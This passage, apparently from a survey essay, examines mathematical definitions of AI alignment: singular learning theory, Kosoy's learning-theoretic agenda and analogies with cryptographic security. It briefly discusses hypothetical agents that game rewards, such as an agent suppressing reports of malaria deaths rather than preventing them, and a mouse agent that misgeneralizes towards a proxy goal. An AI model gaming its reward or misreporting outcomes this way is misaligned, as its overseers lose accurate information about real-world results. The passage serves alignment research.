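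*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects λ to the *minimum description length* principle, which treats learning as compression. Suppose a sender transmits a data set by first sending a model and then the data encoded with that model. The paper proves that some code of this kind needs only about λ·ln n nats more than a code based on the true distribution. In a regular model, the sender has to specify each of the d weights to a precision of about 1/√n, which takes (d/2)·ln n nats. The sender can specify the weights of a singular model less precisely, because many combinations of weights do equally well.

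They then tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, in sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels and recorded the smallest number that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats. Within each model, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ over a range of checkpoints, with R² values of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect line).

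These fits are weaker evidence than they seem. They leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities generally rise during training, so each would correlate with almost anything else that rises steadily. The results still suggest that the estimates track something real within one training run.

For Pythia, the estimated learning coefficients are in the hundreds. Taken literally, a value of 300 would make a model with 6.9 billion weights about as complex as a regular model with 600. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among several serious problems. The estimates also change with β, and the one setting with a theoretical justification, β = 1/ln n, did not give stable estimates. The researchers instead used nβ = 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks had, on average, a loss 3.3 nats higher than the trained one. Such networks are far worse language models,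 so they probably reveal little about the immediate surroundings of w\*.

Defenders of the method argue that it estimates λ accurately on deep linear networks, where the true value is known, and that comparisons within one model require only that the errors be consistent. The second claim is an acknowledged hypothesis. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since one estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a single high-end GPU.

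### Susceptibilities

A single number for a whole network cannot show what any part of it does. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of *susceptibility* from physics, where it means a material's response to a small outside force. They measured how one component of the network responds to a small change in the training data, such as a slightly larger share of computer code.

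Let q be the original data distribution and q′ the code, and mix them in proportions 1−h and h. Choose a component C, such as one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text). Let φ be the rise in loss when the weights of C vary and all others stay fixed. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the posterior. Nobody has to retrain the network to find it, because χ equals minus the covariance between φ and the difference in loss between the two distributions. The same noisy samples that serve to estimate λ also supply this covariance.

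The researchers can calculate χ for a single token in its context and then subtract each head's average. A negative result suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive result suggests that the head suppresses it.

Baker and colleagues applied this to a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets, calculated every head's susceptibility to each token, and looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern accounted for 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other, and it separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The next largest picked out the *induction circuit*, a group of heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Prior" came before "Art" earlier in a text, these heads raise the probability of "Art" the next time "Prior" appears.

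The method found this circuit in all four networks trained from different starting points, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the pattern explains only 1.83% and 0.39% of the variance in the two layers. If earlier experiments hadn't already identified the circuit, it would have been hard to tell that such a small component mattered.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the approach to 780,000 susceptibility vectors from the 14-million-weight Pythia model, and reports responses to hundreds of patterns, such as the start of a sentence, in ordinary language, mathematics and code. Nobody has yet shown that the method can find something like a disposition to flatter users, which would extend over whole conversations.

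Susceptibilities also have a practical limit. To measure how a cow detector responds to a shift towards beaches, a team needs beach pictures, and with enough labelled ones it could test the detector directly. Susceptibilities would be worth measuring if they showed which part of the network relied on grass, or if the response to a few pictures predicted behaviour on many others.

### A mouse that learns in stages

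Much of the training that shapes how AI systems behave now uses reinforcement learning, in which a system's own actions determine what data it sees. The theorem about description length assumes independent examples. Urdshals and colleagues also say that their framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with the *regret* G, the best achievable reward minus the reward a policy earns. A simple policy with higher regret then dominates a complex one until n/ln n reaches the difference in λ divided by the difference in G. The theorem assumes that no possible course of events earns more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This assumption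 holds in deterministic worlds but not in most games of chance.

Their experiment puts a mouse and a piece of cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 cells. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The mouse's network went through three policies:

- It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
- It headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way.
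- It went straight to the cheese.

Over 25 runs, the estimates of λ for these policies averaged 28, 126 and 329. At each change of policy, regret dropped sharply and the estimate jumped, as the theory predicts. The researchers chose settings that made both changes as common as possible, and with some other settings the mouse skipped the middle policy.

Elliott and colleagues explain why this matters for alignment. If training had stopped during the middle stage, the mouse would have pursued the corner instead of the cheese, even though the reward correctly specified the cheese. More training solved this. But if the cheese is always in the corner during training, both policies earn the same reward, and the mouse learns to seek only the corner. This matches the case of equal losses, where more data of the same kind cannot help.

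### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. Watanabe's theorems cover singular models in general, including ones that would be useless on real data. Skalse thinks an explanation has to show why neural networks favour the kinds of function that occur in the world.

A model with one weight, b, illustrates the difficulty. Let T be a table that assigns a random number to every input x, and let the model output

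T(x) + b³·(x − T(x))

At b = 0 the formula reproduces the random table, and at b = 1 it outputs x, a straight line. Near b = 0 the squared error grows only as b⁶, so λ is 1/6. Near b = 1 it grows as (b − 1)², so λ is 1/2. When the data come from the table, a Bayesian learner's excess loss is about 1/(6n), a third of what it would be if they came from the line. By this measure the random table counts as simpler than the line, purely because of how someone wrote the formula.

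Supporters can accept this example. Urdshals and colleagues define simplicity relative to a model's own implicit bias, and *You Are What You Eat* has a section on biases that work against alignment. Neither paper assumes that a low λ is desirable. The theory can also turn a vague question about inductive bias into a measurable one, namely which functions have low λ in a given design.

This defends the theory as a way of describing inductive bias but does not refute Skalse's main point. Researchers still have to show that the functions with low λ in real networks resemble the patterns in real data, and calculations of λ for toy models do not show that.

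### Posteriors and gradient descent

The theorems describe a learner that considers every possible setting of the weights at once, while real training follows a single path. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the weights gradient descent finds are not necessarily those with the highest posterior probability. The posterior can shift from one region to a distant one as soon as the distant region has lower free energy. Gradient descent has to travel between them, and if the loss rises on the way, it might remain in the simple solution long after the posterior has shifted.

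They reply with experiments by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers that learned to fit lines to examples in their input. Training first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one. The mouse also moved from low to high λ. So gradient descent behaves, at least in these cases, somewhat like a posterior receiving more data.

The resemblance is real but not very specific. Arpit and colleagues had already found signs that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize, and many theories would predict that complexity rises as loss falls. A stricter test would be to predict *when* a network will switch, using the measured differences in λ and loss. That would require a rule for converting training steps into a number of examples n, but Elliott and colleagues leave the relation between the posterior and gradient descent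 as an open problem. The prior can also delay or remove a switch, through terms that the simple formula omits.

### Quantities in search of a definition

Singular learning theory does not define aligned generalization. Its λ depends on a loss and a distribution that the theory does not supply, and the value of λ does not indicate whether a behaviour is intended. Nor is λ a property of behaviour. Late in training, the mouse's policy barely changed while its estimated λ drifted downwards, because the network's representation of the same behaviour was becoming simpler. Watanabe has warned, in a passage that Pepin Lehalleur et al. quote, that inspecting the parameters of a singular model cannot establish whether its learning follows the designer's intention.

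The theory could still contribute to a definition whose standard comes from elsewhere. Let A be the set of weight settings that meet the designers' requirements, for instance those that violate at most 1% of the requirements in an Aligned-PAC distribution. One could then call a training set *sufficient* for those requirements if the posterior puts at least 99% of its probability on A. Equivalently, the settings outside A must together have a free energy at least ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, higher than those inside.

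This condition is exact, and unlike any test of a finished model, it addresses what the data lead a learner to become. However, with a million pictures, the cow rule was 382 nats behind the grass rule, so the condition would fail by a wide margin. Nobody can yet estimate free energies for a large network accurately enough to detect a margin of 4.6 nats. Even a training set that met the condition would guarantee the result only for a Bayesian learner. The set A also comes entirely from the list of requirements.

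## The case for a learning theory of agents

Nearly all the guarantees so far rely on the learner having no influence over what data it sees next, which is true of a cow detector. But an agent's actions change what happens to it, so its experience is not a sample drawn beforehand. Vanessa Kosoy, research lead at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), wants to prove the same kind of guarantee for agents.

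In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy aims to build a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She focuses on agents because the catastrophes she fears would come from systems that model the world and plan, and she expects protection against them to come from such systems too. Anyone can ask what it means to have goals, but Petillo notes in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that such questions are intractable without precise terms. Kosoy also doubts that experiments are enough, because without a theory it is hard to know whether their results apply to new domains and larger systems.

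### Regret as a guarantee

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes every day. One takes 30 minutes and the other 40, but the robot doesn't know which is which. If it tries each route ten times and then keeps to the faster one, it loses 100 minutes compared with always taking the faster route. Those 100 minutes are its *regret*. The total stays at 100 however long the robot runs, so its average regret per day shrinks towards zero.

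In general, if the best policy for the true environment earns an average of V\* per step, then

regret after T steps = T·V\* − expected total reward

A set of environments is *learnable* if a single agent's regret grows more slowly than T in each of them. This resembles a PAC guarantee, which must hold for every distribution.

Kosoy contrasts this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts with a prior over all computable environments that gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. By definition it does as well as possible on average over the prior, but it can do badly in the actual world. Kosoy's example is an agent that thinks raising its left arm might send it to hell. Say raising the arm earns 1 point a day, and the agent believes there is a 1% chance that doing so will lose it a million points. Over 1,000 days, the expected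 gain is 990 points and the expected loss is 10,000, so the agent never raises its arm and never learns whether this is safe. If it is, the agent's regret grows by a point every day.

She also notes that people evolved to gather berries and run away from lions yet can design rockets, which suggests that intelligence works in many environments other than those it evolved in. A regret bound would also show how fast an AI learns, and therefore whether it could learn what a person values within a practical time.

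This suggests defining an agent as aligned if, when reward measures what the designers intended, its regret grows more slowly than T in every environment in a stated class. Unlike a PAC guarantee, this definition does not require the agent's experiences to be independent draws from one distribution. Kosoy's list of open problems shows that the definition is far from complete.

### Choices that cannot be undone

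An agent must press one of two buttons at the first step. In environment X, pressing button A brings a reward of 1 at every later step, and pressing button B brings nothing. In environment Y, the rewards are swapped. Over T later steps, an agent that presses A with probability p has an expected regret of (1 − p)·T in X and p·T in Y. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no agent can learn both environments. Kosoy calls such irreversible mistakes *traps*.

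If the class contains X and Y, no possible agent counts as aligned under the definition. Designers could leave environments with traps out of the class, but then the definition would not cover the irreversible catastrophes they most want to prevent.

Whether there is a trap also depends on which uncertainty counts as ignorance and which as chance. Suppose there is only one environment, in which a fair coin decides which button is the good one. The best policy then earns 0.5 per step on average, and an agent that presses either button has no regret, even though it has a 50% chance of losing everything.

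Kosoy's main proposal for handling traps is *delegative reinforcement learning*, in which the agent can pass a decision to a human advisor and learn from what the advisor does. Its guarantee assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and takes the best action at least some of the time. Any action the agent has seen the advisor take in a situation is therefore safe to try there. If the advisor takes the best action 10% of the time, 44 delegations in the same situation give the agent a 99% chance of seeing it. The agent can then experiment with the safe actions and eventually outperform its advisor.

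With the two buttons, delegation works only if the advisor knows which one is good. When Kosoy first published the agenda in 2018, a commenter asked why anyone should assume that such an advisor exists. A person who acts sensibly alone might not do so after an AI has changed their surroundings, for instance by starting to build a nuclear reactor that the person does not understand. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem and suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning, which the AI would learn to do as well. The advisor would not build a reactor without seeing an explanation, so the AI would not either. The commenter thought this amounted to requiring transparency. Kosoy agreed that one could call it that, but said that the transparency would come from the learning protocol and a few mild assumptions, without separate techniques, though she had not yet proved this.

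Kosoy defends starting with strong assumptions. In a reply included in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she describes her method as solving a simplified problem first and then relaxing the assumptions. An earlier protocol required the best action to be the advisor's most likely one. Delegative reinforcement learning requires less, and a later protocol requires less still. This is a reasonable way to do mathematics, but the assumption that the advisor never enters a trap is a strong one for an AI that acts in ways no human has tried.

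A more basic objection in the 2018 discussion was that people avoid catastrophes by thinking, while learning theory describes trial and error. People judged nuclear war to be a bad idea without fighting one, and governments restricted CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, using scientific and policy knowledge that no individual could have discovered alone. Kosoy replied that she uses "learning" to mean any way of performing well in an initially unknown environment, which includes reasoning. For example, an algorithm called posterior sampling picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It doesn't need to test actions already known to be bad.

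Her critic responded by describing an agent that assigns a 5% chance to nuclear war being beneficial, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technology. With posterior sampling, the agent would have a 5% chance of starting a war each time it picked a hypothesis. If the 5% never changed, a war would be more likely than not after 14 picks. Kosoy presumed that the agent would discard the pro-war hypothesis before starting a war. She was looking for a condition on environments under which an agent learns enough at each stage to recognize the traps of the next. She also noted that governments acted on CFCs only after some damage was apparent, so the case is little evidence about dangers that people must handle correctly the first time.

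The critic would abandon regret bounds and look for a good prior instead. Kosoy thought this would not explain why intelligent agents succeed in the actual world. The critic seems right that a regret bound alone cannot cover decisions that allow only one attempt, and delegation more or less works around this limit by getting the missing knowledge from a human. But a prior that treats X and Y as equally likely does not help with the two buttons either. Any theory of safe agents needs a source of knowledge about traps, and a prior contains that knowledge only if whoever chose the prior already had it.

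### Guessing passwords

Even without traps, an environment that is simple to describe can be very slow to learn. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after entering a 40-bit password, one bit at a time. The agent finds out that a password is wrong only after the fortieth bit, and then starts again. There are about 1.1 trillion passwords, so trying them in order takes an average of 22 trillion keystrokes.

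A complete description of this environment needs only a few fixed rules and 40 bits. An agent that knew the password could get from any state to any other within about 80 keystrokes. But every extra bit doubles the number of passwords to try. The password game therefore rules out a regret bound that grows modestly with the length of the description and the time needed to move between states, which is the kind of bound Kosoy says it would be natural to hope for.

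Prediction is much easier than guessing a password. By the union bound, about 157,000 labelled examples are enough to estimate the risk of all 2^40 functions to within one percentage point, because each example is evidence for or against every function, whereas a wrong password eliminates only one candidate.

The definition of an aligned agent therefore cannot require it to quickly behave well in every environment with a short description. To separate what the agent should learn from what it may treat as chance, Kosoy uses *sophistication*, a measure from algorithmic information theory that counts only the structured part of an object's description. In the password game, the rules have structure and the password is random, so the agent would have to learn the rules but would not be at fault for failing to guess the password. Kosoy hopes the resulting bound holds but does not prove it.

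An agent could satisfy such a bound without ever finding an arbitrary fact, even an important one, such as the code that disarms a bomb. But someone who knows the code could tell it to the agent in 40 bits. So what an agent can learn about its user's wishes depends heavily on whether it can ask the user.

### Worlds that no hypothesis describes

An agent can only use hypotheses it can compute with, and none of these will exactly describe a world that contains the agent itself, its users and other AI systems. Learning theorists call such a problem *nonrealizable*. A definition of alignment that relies on a guarantee for every environment in the agent's hypothesis class may therefore not cover the environment where the agent works.

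*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of two players, Alice and Bob, who are learning to play against each other. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. But a strategy that plays well against everything in H may not itself belong to H, in which case at least one player's assumption is false. The usual remedy, as in agnostic PAC learning, is to aim only to do about as well as the best candidate in the class. In reinforcement learning, this usually takes an impractical amount of data.

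Kosoy's alternative is *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. For each action x, a hypothesis h gives a whole set of probability distributions over outcomes. An imaginary adversary may choose a different distribution from the set at every step, so the agent judges each action by its worst case:

value of x = the lowest expected reward among the distributions in h(x)

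Regret is then measured against the action with the best worst case. Suppose a self-driving car gets a reward of 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise. Under the true hypothesis, side streets get it there on time in 80% of trips, and the motorway does so in 40% to 95%, depending on other drivers. The worst-case values are 0.8 and 0.4, so a car that always takes side streets has no regret. In a year when the motorway would have got it there on time in 95% of trips, its passengers arrive on time 15 percentage points less often than they could have. In return, the car does not need an exact model of other drivers.

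Appel and Kosoy point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that several hypotheses can be true at once. If the class also contains the true hypothesis that the motorway is on time in at least 90% of trips, a car with low regret must eventually average about 0.9. An infra-Bayesian agent is therefore only as pessimistic as its best true hypothesis requires.

Appel and Kosoy extend the *decision-estimation coefficient*, a measure of how hard a set of environments is to learn, to hypotheses of this kind. An agent has to balance earning reward now against finding out which hypothesis is true. The coefficient measures how much reward the agent must still risk losing under hypotheses that its observations can barely distinguish from its current beliefs. They use it to show which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow as T raised to a power less than 1.

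Appel and Kosoy also improve on an earlier bound for agents that act in repeated episodes. For T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions, the earlier bound was H²·(SAT²)^(1/3) and the new one is H·√(S³AT), leaving out constants and logarithms. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and 100 million episodes, the earlier bound is 100 million and the new one is 20 million. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its bound.

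In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy applies the same idea to prediction. Suppose the true hypothesis allows rain or sun tomorrow but rules out snow. A learner that predicts "rain or sun" is correct if it rains, but one that predicts "rain, sun or snow" is wrong whatever the weather, because its prediction includes snow. Kosoy proves that, for any hypothesis class, the number of mistakes the best learner makes over N predictions is either constant or grows in proportion to √N or N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

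Kosoy and Pathak consider computing time in a special case where actions and outcomes are points in two balls, and a hypothesis fixes some linear relations between an action and its average outcome. The learner uses an ellipsoid to record which combinations of action and outcome seem possible. It repeats the action with the best worst case for a while, averages the outcomes, and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average falls outside it. The learner never has to learn about outcomes that the adversary could choose but doesn't.

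This simple method has a regret of about T^(2/3), and a refined version that runs in a practical amount of time reaches about √T. For a million steps, that is roughly 10,000 compared with 1,000, again ignoring constants. No learner can do much better than √T. But several small generalizations are NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient algorithm solves them in every case. Real environments are far more complicated than this special case, so an efficient learner for them will have to exploit structure that these generalizations lack.

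### Values that concern things nobody observes

Someone who wants fewer people to die of malaria also cares about deaths that nobody will report. Reinforcement learning normally calculates reward from what the agent observes. An agent judged by reported deaths can therefore keep its regret low by preventing either deaths or reports of them. Kosoy, quoted in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, thinks it is important to understand how agents can have utility functions that depend on unobservable quantities.

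One fix is to have the agent estimate the number of deaths from the reports. But the estimate averages over many possible worlds, so a guarantee about it is not a guarantee about the actual world. Agents with different sensors would also have no shared terms for comparing their preferences, so one could not even state that their preferences are aligned.

Kosoy would instead attach rewards to states of the world. This makes learning harder, even without traps. If only one of two treatments works, and the agent receives the same reports whichever one it is, the agent can switch treatments at any time but cannot learn whether it should. By the same arithmetic as for the buttons, its regret is at least T/2 in one of the two possible worlds. A definition of alignment that covers unobserved outcomes therefore needs an assumption that connects them to something the agent can observe.

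### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy proposes that an AI is aligned if it approximately maximizes the expected value of the user's utility function, calculated using the user's beliefs. She argues that a user would be rational to choose such an AI. The AI can still know more than the user, because it starts from the same beliefs and updates them on more evidence.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua need someone to write down requirements, whereas this criterion takes the intention from the user directly. *Physicalist Superimitation* is an informal plan for building an AI that meets it. The AI would work as follows:

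1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find all the computations that qualify as agents.
2. Identify the user among them. The AI starts out in a room with the user, where each quickly affects what the other sees, and it looks for the agent in this tight causal loop. It discards hypotheses with no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function from the user as they were before the AI began to influence them, so that it has no incentive to change the user.
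4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility over all the remaining hypotheses.

The third step is difficult because any behaviour maximizes some utility function, if only one that rewards exactly that behaviour. Kosoy therefore penalizes contrived explanations. A utility function that takes as many bits to describe as the behaviour itself explains nothing, so the AI would look for a short one that the user pursues well. Her first version of this method works best for a nearly perfect agent, but such an agent leaves little for an AI to improve. With an imperfect user, errors in the inferred utility function could cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy would give the AI more computing power than the user so that it has a real advantage.

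The plan is "physicalist" because its hypotheses describe which computations the universe runs, rather than what the AI observes. This would let the AI and the user describe the world in the same terms. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence will reach similar conclusions. The AI needs this agreement to act on the user's beliefs, but humans may not be agents of this kind. The framework also cannot represent a wish that a computation not run, so the AI might ignore a user who wants nobody to simulate a person in pain. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls this constraint bizarre, and in a later review she reports a proposed solution.

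This criterion is in some tension with Kosoy's case for regret bounds. She wanted guarantees for each environment because an average over a prior can hide a failure in the actual world, yet her criterion is an average over the user's beliefs. In environments without traps, enough evidence makes the starting beliefs unimportant. She admits that they matter when there are traps, though perhaps not critically. An AI could therefore satisfy the criterion and still cause an irreversible disaster that its user had thought very unlikely. The gamble would have been reasonable given the user's beliefs, but most people want more than that from an aligned system.

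The criterion also assumes a single user. Kosoy leaves the extension to groups "as an exercise to the reader".

### The distance from deep learning

Most efficient algorithms with regret bounds work only for environments with few states. An environment with just a hundred objects, each with ten possible positions, has 10^100 states. Kosoy is looking for a language for building hypotheses from parts, rich enough to describe the real world but simple enough for an agent to plan with.

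She thinks it plausible that transformers already learn with something like the prior she is looking for. But she gives the theory of deep learning a low priority, partly because many academics work on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable as well as safer. These are good reasons to divide up the work, but they don't show that a theorem about her agents would apply to the systems companies train. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time.

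Experiments have barely begun. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first working infra-Bayesian agent. It handles only problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state. In one environment with unspecified probabilities, it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary reinforcement learning agents.

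They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. The agent took only the closed box, the policy that earns the most. The puzzle is artificial, but people also adjust to what they expect an AI to do, whereas standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment does not react to the agent's policy.

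One reviewer of the 2023 agenda thought this kind of theory was overrated as a way to reduce existential risk, compared with plans to automate alignment research. Another replied, in effect, that automated researchers will need problems to work on, and that Kosoy's would be good ones.

The most useful theoretical advance would be an efficient infra-Bayesian learner for long sequences of decisions in worlds with many states. Experimenters could also train transformers on small environments in which fixed rules govern some events and an adversary controls the rest, then measure whether regret against the worst-case value grows like √T or like T. To test delegation, they could have AI agents in simulated tasks pass risky decisions to human advisors and count how often the advisors make an irreversible mistake, a rate the proofs currently assume is zero.

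## Does a definition need a theory that explains generalization?

People can define a property before they can explain how systems come to have it. Cryptographers, for example, have had an exact definition of secure encryption since the 1980s, but they still cannot prove that any public-key scheme meets it without relying on an unproven assumption. Sceptics are therefore wrong to call learning theory a poor source of definitions just because it can't explain why deep networks generalize.

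### Semantic security as a game

A public-key scheme lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a matching secret key can decrypt it. Early designers looked for functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert without the secret key. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, argued that this was not enough, because a function can be hard to invert on random numbers but easy on English sentences. It can also hide a message as a whole while leaking part of it. For example, if two people play cards over the telephone and one can work out the suits of the other's cards, the encryption has failed, even if the exact cards stay secret.

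Goldwasser and Micali instead required that an eavesdropper could compute without the encryption anything they can efficiently compute about a message with it. They made this requirement precise by comparing games. Suppose a company tells its broker to buy on 70% of days and sell on the rest.

- In the first game, the adversary guesses the message without seeing anything. The best strategy is always to guess "buy", which is right 70% of the time.
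- In the harder game, the adversary studies the encryption algorithm and chooses any fact about the message to guess. Someone then draws a message at random and gives the adversary its encryption.

A scheme is *semantically secure* if no efficient adversary does noticeably better at guessing any such fact with the encryption than without it.

"Efficient" and "noticeably" both depend on a security parameter k, which sets the key length. An efficient adversary is a circuit whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of k. An advantage is *negligible* if it eventually falls below each of 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on as k grows. An adversary with an advantage of 1/k² can detect it by repeating the attack about k⁴ times, which is still efficient, but no efficient number of repetitions makes a negligible advantage noticeable.

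This definition excluded some well-known schemes. Basic RSA always encrypts a given message the same way, so an eavesdropper who suspects the message is "sell" can encrypt "sell" and compare the results.

### What complexity theory supplied

Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts each bit using a random number. The receiver publishes n, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that is not a *quadratic residue* modulo n, meaning that no square leaves remainder y when divided by n. To send 0, the sender picks a random x and sends the remainder of x² divided by n. To send 1, the sender uses y·x² instead of x².

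With the primes 7 and 11, n is 77, and y can be 6. If x is 10, the encryption of 0 is 23 and the encryption of 1 is 61. The receiver knows that squares of numbers not divisible by 7 leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. Since 23 leaves 2 and 61 leaves 5, the first number stands for 0 and the second for 1. When the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two kinds of number apart without knowing the primes.

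The security proof is a *reduction*, which turns any successful attack on the scheme into a method for solving the underlying problem. Suppose an eavesdropper's program outputs 1 on 60% of encryptions of one 100-bit message and on 50% of encryptions of another. We can change the first message into the second one bit at a time, in at most 100 steps. The total shift is ten percentage points, so at least one step must change how often the program outputs 1 by 0.1 percentage points or more. If we replace the encryption of the bit changed in that step with an unknown number, the program's output gives a slight hint about whether the number is a quadratic residue.

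A guess based on the hint is right about 50.05% of the time. But multiplying the unknown number by random squares produces fresh numbers of the same kind, so the guess can be repeated. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 9.2 million repetitions are enough for 99% reliability. Anyone who could tell the messages apart could therefore decide which numbers are quadratic residues.

Goldwasser and Micali could not prove that this problem is hard. They noted that complexity theorists had not yet proved even a modest lower bound on the time needed to solve any natural NP-complete problem, and they pointed to number-theoretic problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for centuries. So complexity theory provided a class of adversaries, a standard for what counts as small, and a way to derive security from a stated assumption, but it did not explain why the assumption should be true.

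They also checked their definition against a second one, *polynomial security*, which requires that no efficient adversary can find two messages whose encryptions it can tell apart. Every scheme that meets this definition is also semantically secure. This link between two differently motivated definitions is some evidence that they capture what people meant by secrecy.

### The same parts in learning theory

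Aligned-PAC learning, which evaluates a model by the share of requirements it violates, has a rough counterpart to each part of this structure.

| Part | Semantic security | Aligned-PAC learning |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Any efficient eavesdropper | Any bad model fixed before the test, and an unlucky sample |
| Small quantity | Advantage over guessing | Share ε of requirements violated, and chance δ of a misleading test |
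| Reduction | From telling messages apart to deciding quadratic residuosity | From meeting every training requirement to minimizing a weighted average loss |
| Assumption | Quadratic residuosity is hard | Requirements are independent draws, and training nearly minimizes the true weighted loss |

The match is weakest for the adversary. The margin certificate covers every model fixed before the draw, even one designed to pass. But a random draw does not respond to anyone's choices, whereas the eavesdropper decides what to guess after studying the algorithm.

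Lowering δ from 5% to 2^−40, or about one in a trillion, raises the number of requirements in the margin certificate only from 600 to 5,546. Lowering ε from 1% to 2^−40 raises that number to about 6.6 trillion. Random sampling can therefore make the chance of a misleading test negligible in roughly the cryptographer's sense, but it cannot show that the share of violated requirements is negligible.

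Proxy-boosting, which trains repeatedly with more weight on violated requirements, closely resembles a cryptographic reduction. Under the theorem's conditions, if the resulting collection of models still violates the training requirements, then, except with small probability, the training step did not satisfy the oracle assumption.

The assumptions differ most in how evidence for them can accumulate. The hardness of factoring is a single precise claim, and anyone who refuted it would become famous, whereas the oracle assumption is a different claim for every network and data set, and few people would notice if it failed for one of them.

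The definition is as exact as that of semantic security, even though no bound explains deep networks. But cryptographers also had a scheme and a widely trusted reason to believe that it met their definition. Learning theory does not yet have an equivalent for large networks.

### Why learning cannot always be easy

Alignment researchers need gradient descent to succeed. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) showed that assuming efficient training finds a good model whenever one exists conflicts with the assumptions behind public-key cryptography, which needs problems that are hard for everyone.

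Anyone can use a public key to encrypt random bits and so produce unlimited labelled examples, each pairing an encryption with its bit. Decryption with the secret key labels them all correctly. If the key has 2,048 bits, there are at most 2^2048 candidate rules, and by the union bound 7.1 million examples are enough to estimate the risk of all of them to within one percentage point. The data are therefore sufficient to identify a good rule, but an efficient learner that found one from them would have broken the encryption.

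Kearns and Valiant used reductions of this kind to show that an efficient PAC learner for Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false inputs with "and", "or" and "not", could be used to break several well-known cryptosystems. The result holds whatever form the learner's hypotheses take. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, extended such results to learners that can choose inputs and receive their labels. Their results cover constant-depth threshold circuits, a simple kind of neural network.

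These are worst-case results, and photographs of cows differ from encrypted messages, so a narrower assumption could still hold, such as that networks of a certain design learn certain kinds of natural rule. But to state such an assumption, someone has to know which rules those are, and the sceptics' objection is strong here. People can define aligned generalization without a theory of why networks generalize, but they may need at least part of such a theory to find an assumption that others would trust.

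Fortnow (2026) analyzes trained systems without any theory of training in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* He models a trained system as a probability distribution over n-bit strings. A polynomial-size circuit can calculate the probabilities, and none of them is too close to zero. He argues that language models fit this description, since they calculate a probability for each next token and never give any token a probability of zero.

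Fortnow bases his notion of a good model on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Like Kosoy's measure of sophistication, his account separates structure in the data from randomness. He then asks what such a model can learn from a cryptographic *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short random key into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits.

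Suppose the generator stretches a 128-bit key into 1,000 bits. Its outputs are highly structured, and their distribution is 872 bits of KL divergence from uniform. Yet Fortnow's theorem implies that, for long enough keys and strings, any efficient model that predicts these outputs at least as well as uniform guessing must be almost exactly uniform. A model that did noticeably better would give the generator's outputs higher probabilities than truly random strings, and anyone could use that difference to tell the two apart.

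The theorem describes trained models exactly without mentioning gradient descent, so a cryptographic assumption can support results about machine learning. However, the theorem is about what models cannot learn. Fortnow also notes that an efficient learner can't always find the best efficient model. A model with a cipher's secret key stored in its weights could recover messages from their encryptions, but a learner that found such a model from examples would have broken the cipher. Aligned generalization therefore cannot mean "as good as the best efficient model", because on some tasks no efficient learner could achieve that.

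### Checking a model from an untrusted seller

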